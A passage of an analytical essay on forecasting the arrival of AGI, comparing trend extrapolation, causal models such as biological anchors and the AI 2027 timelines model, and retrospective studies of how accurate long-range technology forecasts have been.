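In one respect, a 2,000-hour horizon may be more than AGI needs. Much of an accountant's year consists of tasks that take hours or days, and a program that did each of them well might replace the accountant without completing a year-long project. The program would still have to know the client, notice when a request makes no sense and decide what to do next. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

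If the trend continues, AI systems would reach a 2,000-hour time horizon on software tasks several years before the deadline in the 2036 question. If their horizon on the hardest kinds of cognitive work is a thousand times shorter but grows at the same rate, it would need another ten doublings to reach the same level. That would take until late 2031 if each doubling takes four months, or late 2035 if each takes 207 days. If the horizon is ten thousand times shorter, the slower trend would miss the deadline.

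This calculation works only for abilities that already show measurable growth. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. A success rate of zero has no doubling time, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict when models will succeed.

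## What does causal reasoning add, and where does it fail?

A forecaster who has no trend to extend, or suspects that one is about to end, can ask what causes the outcome. Engineers did this with processor clock speeds and knew, well before the long rise ended, why it would end.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. For decades manufacturers raised it by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. The power that the transistors use in switching is proportional to:

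capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension and the voltage by 30%. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, voltage squared falls to 0.49, and clock speed can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Each transistor's power and area both fall to 0.49 of their old values, so the chip runs no hotter. If the voltage stays the same but the clock speed still rises, each transistor uses as much power as before in about half the area, so the heat per square millimetre about doubles.

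Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this scaling in 1974 and identified the current leakage that would eventually end it. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, drops by 100 millivolts. But the threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage, or the transistor becomes slow.

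In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors judged that leakage would remain manageable until about 2004. In its 1999 roadmap, a shared planning document, the chip industry warned of a "red brick wall" of unsolved problems that could block further shrinking by 2005, and in the 2001 edition it moved the possible date up to 2003. Clock speeds stalled around 2004.

Nobody could have learned this by extending the trend. Yet the roadmap's figures for future clock speeds kept rising by about 17% a year until the 2007 edition cut the rate to about 8%. From the 4.7 GHz in that edition, growth of 17% a year would reach about 50 GHz by 2022, and 8% would reach about 15 GHz. The fastest desktop processors on sale in 2022 ran at just under 6 GHz. The roadmap described its figures as targets rather than predictions, but a software company planning for faster chips could easily have taken them as forecasts.

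The engineers knew what the obstacle was and roughly when it would arrive, but not whether somebody would find a way round it. There are many warnings on record that progress might stall, but apparently no prediction that it would. The industry had overcome earlier obstacles, which gave people a reason to discount the physics. Dennard later remarked that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost. Engineers did solve part of the problem. In 2007 Intel launched chips with a new insulating material that reduced a different kind of leakage, but this did not restore the earlier growth in clock speed.

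Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who understand their subject less well than Dennard did should claim less. When the causes differ from those in any earlier case, he recommends a "weak inside view", which uses causal reasoning only for loose, qualitative conclusions. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he said he could perhaps argue that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve.

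A weak inside view of the 2036 question supports the claim that AI able to do AI research would bring AGI sooner, but it doesn't give a year. This vagueness makes mistakes harder to catch, because "progress should speed up" is compatible with AGI in 2030 or in 2090. Hanson's objection to concepts that few others have tested also applies here.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses causal reasoning to make a numerical estimate. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does to some minimal standard. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, he would start from the resources the human brain needs. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate its effects.

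One of his examples is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could do at the time. It includes none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics.

Another is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started with the roughly 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models could affect. He assumed that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, a share taken from a study of computer vision, and that it would cut the cost of each task by about 15%. The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15, is about 0.7%.

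Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology like today's language models, only better. But he objects to holding the 20% fixed for a decade. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for half of those, the same calculation would give 4.5%.

These examples support Erdil less clearly than he suggests. Ng was describing the AI of 2016, not forecasting that of 2025. Erdil also criticises the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that whether a computer can perform a task depends on whether a programmer can write rules for it. But their claim is a causal model, and deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, proved it wrong.

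Erdil's own calculation starts from four things that should be enough to build a system that matches the brain at a cognitive task:

- 10^15 operations per second to run it, roughly the brain's estimated rate;
- 10^24 operations to train it, the brain's total by age 30, which Davidson also used;
- as much data as a person takes in over those years;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

He thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks. Evolution found the fourth, and he argues from physical limits that its search took far fewer than 10^45 operations. By early 2025, AI developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total, and Erdil expected that total to grow about a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by the end of the decade. He spreads the probability of success evenly over the remaining powers of ten:

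chance of success = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10^26 instead gives 3/19, or 16%. Erdil then halves the 20% because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. If computation kept growing at the same pace until the end of 2036, it would increase about a millionfold, and the chance would be 40%, or 20% after halving. Costs make that pace hard to sustain for so long.

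The even spread matters a great deal. The table starts from 10^30 operations each time, before any halving.

| Assumption about the search for the algorithm | Chance of success by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Even spread up to 10^45 | 20% |
| Even spread up to 10^41, Davidson's figure for the nervous systems of all animals during evolution | 27% |
| Probability rises steadily from zero at 10^30 to its highest at 10^45 | 4% |
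| Probability is highest at 10^30 and falls steadily to zero at 10^45 | 36% |

Erdil uses causal reasoning to set the limits of the range, but biology doesn't determine how to distribute probability between them. He chooses the even spread because he has no simple way to narrow it down, much as Davidson did in his last compute version. The calculation also counts every operation as part of the search, although companies use many of them to run products or to train models with algorithms they already have. But human researchers can find an algorithm by thinking, which evolution could not do. Erdil adds that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation, which would raise the chance.

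His qualitative forecast is easier to check. He expects AI to master scientific reasoning earlier than many economists do, because human brains probably have less efficient algorithms for science than for perception and movement. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra compared her January predictions for the year with progress by mid-August and found that mathematics was clearly the furthest ahead. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open questions, but she could find no documented case of an AI organising a birthday party for about twenty guests.

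The lead in mathematics fits Erdil's forecast. But a forecaster could have predicted the same lead just from knowing that computers can check proofs automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics.

### Biological anchors

Kokotajlo's lists of outside views and inside views both include Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which combines several tools. In the report, she asked when developers could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she says that AI would count as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

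Her model has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would need, using several biological comparisons (the anchors), such as the processing a human brain does or all the computation in evolution, and give each a weight.
2. Forecast the effective computation available each year by multiplying spending, operations per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms.
3. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that developers could meet by then.

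The first step is an analogy, and the second extrapolates trends. The causal claim that more training computation produces more capable AI connects them.

In 2020, the model's central estimate for transformative AI was in the 2050s. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from her earlier 15%) and 60% by 2050.

Cotra gave several reasons for the change. First, she had lowered the threshold. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, because that would quickly lead to everything else. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made it ten times faster, the work would take only one year. The argument is sensible, but it means part of the increase from 15% to 35% came from changing the target. She had also underestimated, by a factor of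 nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which was equivalent to about eight years of the price decline she had assumed.

In early 2026, Scott Alexander examined where Cotra's forecast had gone wrong in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had forecast spending and the price of computation fairly well. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch's figure is 200%, or a tripling every year.

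She had relied mainly on the image recognition study that Davidson also used, in which efficiency rose by about 68% a year. She reduced that rate because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain, than on old tests like the one in that study.

In total, Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase, roughly what her model required, would take 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual rate. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which included AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the median moved to 2030.

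Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was good and that one bad parameter ruined the forecast. Progress has followed computation, as she assumed. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to make her calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees no shift that large so far. Nobody has tested the corrected date of 2030. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion. This is weak support, because the same rapid progress has influenced both.

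A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs. Cotra judged that AI would need about 300 times as much computation as the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander later highlighted this comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*.

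### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans that year, along with a model of when this might begin. The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the forecasters:

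1. start from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, then about 15 minutes;
2. choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, which one forecaster put at six weeks and another at ten years;
3. extend the trend to that point, with a first doubling time of about four and a half months;
4. add time for the system to become fast and cheap enough;
5. shorten the total to allow for AI's growing help with AI research.

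They repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The choice of curve in the third step has the largest effect. The team gave about 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Before any help from AI research, n doublings then take:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The pseudonymous physicist titotal showed how strange this is by changing the starting point. The table uses working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

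| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months if the doubling time stays constant | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

On the faster curve, an AI that starts out 60 billion times worse arrives only eight months later.

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project answered that the doubling time should depend on the horizon an AI has reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also start with slower doublings. That resolves the nanosecond example, but the 10% was still a guess. At 8%, the team's central value for its next model, the limit would be 56 months instead of 45.

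METR's data were not enough to determine which growth curve was right. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three parameters, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The model also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that research in 2022 was slower with AI tools than it would have been without them. A programming error caused this. The team meant AI's speed-up of research to grow from 10% to the 750% that it expected from a superhuman coder. At the halfway point in research progress, AI should have been making research 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06 times. Correcting this error alone moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later.

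This correction and others, mostly from the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, moved the median in one forecaster's version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The team still defends the faster curve and now thinks it deserved more than 45% of the weight. One argument is that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

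The other argument is that long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tried to quantify this by judging how much harder each increase in task length would be. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last when comparing hours with weeks, and about 30% easier when comparing weeks with years.

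The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve will bend upwards. That could happen in 2027, or just before AGI arrives in 2060. The second argument favours an earlier bend, but its numbers are one person's intuitions. With the error fixed, the faster curve matches past horizons much better. The team attributes this largely to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it.

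The AI Futures Project answered the wider complaint that people should not base decisions on such a model by saying that the alternative is intuition alone, and that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already relying on some guess about AGI. This is a good reason to build models but a weaker reason to trust a particular date, as the team's own revisions suggest.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of its first year. Based on that comparison, the scenario's takeoff, the period from automated coding to AI far beyond human ability, would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In the original scenario, the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who made the comparison, expected full automation of coding later than mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

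The authors' personal forecasts also account for factors outside the model, and have moved in both directions. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

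A median of 2035 means slightly more than an even chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier than that of the team's newer model, because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. His forecast for the automated coder was a year and a half later than the model's.

### Long chains, guesses and missing steps

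Dennard's warning about leakage depended on a short chain of measurable quantities. Forecasts of AGI need many more steps, and some of their inputs are guesses. Suppose a forecaster estimates the computation AGI requires by multiplying five factors, each typically wrong by a factor of three. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, and it will be wrong by a factor of 243 if they all point the same way.

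Even a 243-fold error shifts the date by only a little over two years, with effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year, which is how Cotra's forecast went so far wrong. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other three main inputs.

Adding steps to a forecast can also make it harder to see which parts are guesses. In its more complicated method, the AI 2027 team fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks to estimate when AI would reach the level of the best humans. Titotal found that the program never used this curve. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which the team said the curve had informed. Once AI reached that level on the benchmark, their central estimates allowed about 18 months for the time horizon to grow, then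 about two more years to close the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work at a company. Those estimates also relied heavily on judgement.

Leaving a factor out of a causal model can make its forecast too early or too late. Cotra's original model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and adding it brought the median forward from 2053 to Davidson's 2043. The AI 2027 model left out regulation and possible shortages of data or investment. When Lifland published it, he put his own median later than the model's because he expected the missing factors, on balance, to cause delay.

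Model builders can at least show how much each guess matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for treating algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range. A range of 30% to 200% a year would have been wide in 2020, but it would have included the actual rate. With her other growth rates unchanged, the twelve powers of ten would have taken 22 years at 30% and 13 years at 200%, so she would have known to investigate this input first.

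## How accurate has each tool been over ten years or more?

Critics found the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast within six years, but many predictions about AGI will take longer to test. To get results sooner, some researchers have checked which forecasts from decades ago came true. Only a few of them compared forecasting methods.

### Trends against expert opinion

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300 technology forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

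Only two of the nine features examined, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate. Experts named the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

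Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long forecasts only, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Mullins (2018) used the same 30% rule to check 435 forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

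| Method | Successful forecasts | Average error in the date, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 38 of 80 (48%) | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend | 15 of 37 (41%) | 7.3 years |
| Model | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 (30%) | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 (16%) | 10.1 years |

Each method's score in the table depends heavily on a few documents, including the score for trend extrapolation, which seems to do best. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report. Nearly all the quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents. A NASA study of space technology got 19 of 28 right, a United Nations study of urban growth got 17 of 40, and a United Nations study of agriculture got 2 of 10. Without the NASA study, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to about 37%, the same as for models.

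Forecasters also applied the methods to different questions. Predicting a city's size by extending its past growth is probably easier than predicting inventions, which RAND's experts often had to do. The results are therefore some evidence that trends beat expert opinion, but hardly any evidence that trends beat models. When Mullins compared the success rates of trends and models, the difference was not significant.

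She also concluded that every method did better than a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time, but her test doesn't support this. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and finding that none was doesn't show that they were all better. In the data she used for the test, expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. Quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, well above the 21% she estimated for guessing.

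In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doubts the 21% figure and advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results. One reason is that she treated every forecast as a prediction of a date. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast can be scored as 3% too high or five years too early. It counts as a success under the 30% rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to miss by more than eight years.

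Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time, and those of more than twenty years 36%. The widening margin may help explain this, because a thirty-year forecast counted as correct if the event fell within an 18-year window, while the window for a ten-year forecast was only six years.

Mullins had no category for analogies or reference classes, so the evidence for those tools comes from the shorter tests described earlier, such as Green and Armstrong's conflict forecasts and the British transport budgets. For trends, Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of costs up to 20 years ahead are better evidence than any of these scores, because Farmer and Lafond applied one method to every technology.

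### Forecasts of computing and of weapons

Other researchers scored old forecasts without separating them by method. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, so Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. But the panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and fewer than about half in every other field.

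Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because, in 1967, its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs were falling. This fits the case for trend extrapolation, but he offered the explanation after the results were known and did not compare people who extended those trends with people who ignored them.

Kott and Perconti's own study gave a more favorable result. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. Average accuracy was 76%, with 87% for information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 65% for physical ones, such as guns and vehicles. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) cites the result as a reason for NATO to use long-term forecasts in planning its research.

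The scoring was far more generous than the 30% rule. A prediction counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even in experimental use, no matter how early it had appeared. One prediction was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s.

The researchers also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". Removing caveats and combining forecasts from people who disagreed probably both made the forecasters look less accurate. One statement was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have one. These cannot both be true, however much the forecasters knew. Four of the nine statements in the least accurate category, weapons aimed at visible targets, belong to contradictory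 pairs like this one.

The 76% and the 14% therefore measure different things. Kott and Perconti's result is encouraging for a planner who only needs to know which technologies will exist in some form within 25 years. The 2036 question has a deadline and a strict definition, so it is closer to the forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored.

### How quickly does accuracy fall?

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines how the same person's accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Studies of old documents can't show this, because different people made the short and the long forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national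 borders. The last answers became known in 2022.

The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a 90% forecast of an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
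| Average error of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average error of others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in error per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Forecast errors grew with the time horizon for both nuclear weapons and borders, but two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders.

Part of the increase in error arises because changes are more common over longer periods, not because foresight weakens. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had a change within five years, compared with five within 25 years. A forecaster who knew those frequencies and gave every country the same probability would have had an average error of 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. That increase of 0.08 is about twice the real forecasters' increase, which at 0.002 a year would be 0.04 over the same 20 years.

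This uniform forecast is also the closest these studies come to a long-range test of reference classes. Tetlock and colleagues compared people with a rule that always predicted the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists still beat the rule on nuclear weapons because they knew, for instance, that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power. Both groups beat it on borders. A base rate without any information about the case was therefore a weak benchmark, as Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula would suggest when people can tell the cases apart.

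Only 13 people answered in 1988, four of them specialists, and only 34 in 1997. They worked fast and had to choose probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen topics that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

### Why so little is known

The table brings the studies together.

| Study | What it scored | Horizon | Does it compare methods? |
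|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Mostly under 20 years | Yes, quantitative methods with others, including expert opinion |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts in several fields | 10 years or more | Yes, trends with models, scenarios and expert opinion |
| Albright | 100 predicted innovations | 33 years | No |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 predicted military technologies | 20 to 30 years | No |
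| Tetlock and colleagues | Probabilities on 82 political questions | 5, 10 and 25 years | Only people's judgement with simple baselines |

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 RAND report, which predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet might qualify, but if it means billions, the prediction was decades too early. The report also predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed they must be misreading the prediction.

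When it is unclear whether a forecast came true, a judge who knows what happened can favour the forecaster without meaning to. The risk is greater when forecasters grade themselves. Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his predictions for 2009 entirely correct, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of them true.

The surviving forecasts are also a biased sample. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and her team could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Forecasts that people published, kept and still remember are probably better argued than most, or better known for being wrong.

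Hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence, or badly overconfident, having claimed 90%. Most of them also didn't expect anyone to check their forecasts, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard*, he began grading dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space that he had published a year earlier, and he promised to repeat this every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged, but he does the grading himself.

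The largest gap in the evidence is on transformative technologies themselves. A study that scores a list of predictions does not penalise forecasters for what they left out. A forecaster in 1990 who named only technologies already in laboratories could have scored very well while missing whatever changed the world most. Kott and Perconti call this the more profound limitation of their work. Because transformative technologies are rare, even a complete record of the past century's forecasts would contain few that foresaw one.

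### Dates for AGI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in 15 to 25 years. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and amateurs gave similar dates, but AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison.

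This clustering suggests that many people chose a comfortably distant date instead of calculating one. It is weak evidence about whether AGI will come by 2036, because people who keep predicting AGI in "twenty years" will eventually be right if it arrives at all.

Surveys of AI researchers reduce the influence of individual enthusiasts, but the answers are unstable. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about fully automating every occupation, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

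### A test on benchmarks

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) gave probabilities for threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and few people in either group changed their minds after four months of discussion. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of these threats.

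The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament in 2022 and included some short-range questions. In 2025 it compared the forecasts with what had happened. Three of the AI questions were about the best scores by June 2025 on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

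| Result | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on progress in language models, so the joint probability could have been as high as that of the least likely one, the Olympiad result, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. The specialists still did better, but the four results are closer to a single test of each group's accuracy than to four separate tests.

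The same people expected too much of clean energy, expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they did not always underestimate technology.

### Would a simple trend have done better?

Extrapolating the trend would have come close to the actual result on the MMLU benchmark. The language model GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and the best model in March 2022 scored about 67.5%. To keep an extrapolation below 100%, a forecaster can convert each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), the scale that METR uses for success rates, and extend a straight line through the converted scores. This gives about 92% for June 2025. The leading models had reached just over 90% by then, and the superforecasters had given that result a probability of only 7.2%.

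Trend extrapolation can easily fail, as it did on the MATH test. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the test in 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. They extended the relation between model size and score and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion parameters (about 5 × 10^11). Google had trained it on mathematical text and let it work through each problem in steps, so size was no longer the main cause of improvement.

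Human forecasters also predicted MATH scores badly. The forecasts that AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 had a median of 12.7% for June 2022. After Minerva, a line through the two known scores would have reached more than 99% by June 2025, not far above the actual score. But few forecasters would have trusted a line based on a single increase. For the Olympiad, there was no useful series to extend in 2022.

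Plain extrapolation would therefore have beaten the tournament's forecasters on tests with a few years of steady scores, if whoever was extrapolating chose the right series. Extending the recent trend in the longer METR record also did better than Cotra's more cautious forecast for 2026, which gives some further support for extrapolation. In both cases, the right series is easier to identify in hindsight.

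### From benchmarks to 2036

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, although benchmark scores kept rising. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasts of AGI are too late as well.

That move is weaker evidence than it seems. If people think an event has the same chance of happening every year, their median date gets a year later for each year it doesn't happen, even without bad news. The question also has unusual conditions. A single system must do well on a school mathematics exam and a reading test, learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a conversation test modelled on a contest that no longer runs. Forecasters may have moved their dates because nobody is trying to meet those conditions, in which case the move isn't evidence about whether software can do an accountant's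 job.

More seriously, accuracy over three years may not carry over to ten or more. Like METR's time horizons, benchmark scores don't show how close a system is to AGI. Someone could have predicted MATH scores correctly because they understood how quickly language models were improving, and still be wrong about how many jobs those models could do.

Tetlock and colleagues found that, as forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists already had an advantage in the short-range forecasts, than on borders, where they had none. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, the specialists' better benchmark forecasts for 2025 are a reason to trust them somewhat more than superforecasters about 2036. But this pattern comes from only two topics.

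## How can the tools be combined into one forecast?

Forecasters who use different tools can disagree about AGI by decades. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared five models of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. The two causal models were Cotra's biological anchors, with a median of 2052, and a model of when computers could copy a whole human brain, with a median of 2064. The other three models relied on past frequencies or rates, and all had medians after 2100. They were Davidson's report, an extension of Hanson's series of growth jumps, and a projection from how often AI researchers had made important discoveries.

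These figures are out of date, because Cotra's critics have corrected her growth rates and several more years have passed without AGI, but they still show where the tools differ. Cotra's model and Davidson's gave similar probabilities for 2030, at 8% and 6%, but very different ones for 2050, at 47% and 11%. In Cotra's model, developers can probably afford enough computation by the middle of the century. Davidson's model leaves a large chance that AGI needs centuries of effort, which Epoch AI interprets as a future in which AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs.

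A forecaster who takes both models seriously can use one as a starting point and update it, weight the models by how well they predicted the past, or pool their forecasts. These methods can give quite different results from the same inputs.

### Updating a base rate

To update a base rate, a forecaster first converts it into odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The rule is then:

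new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

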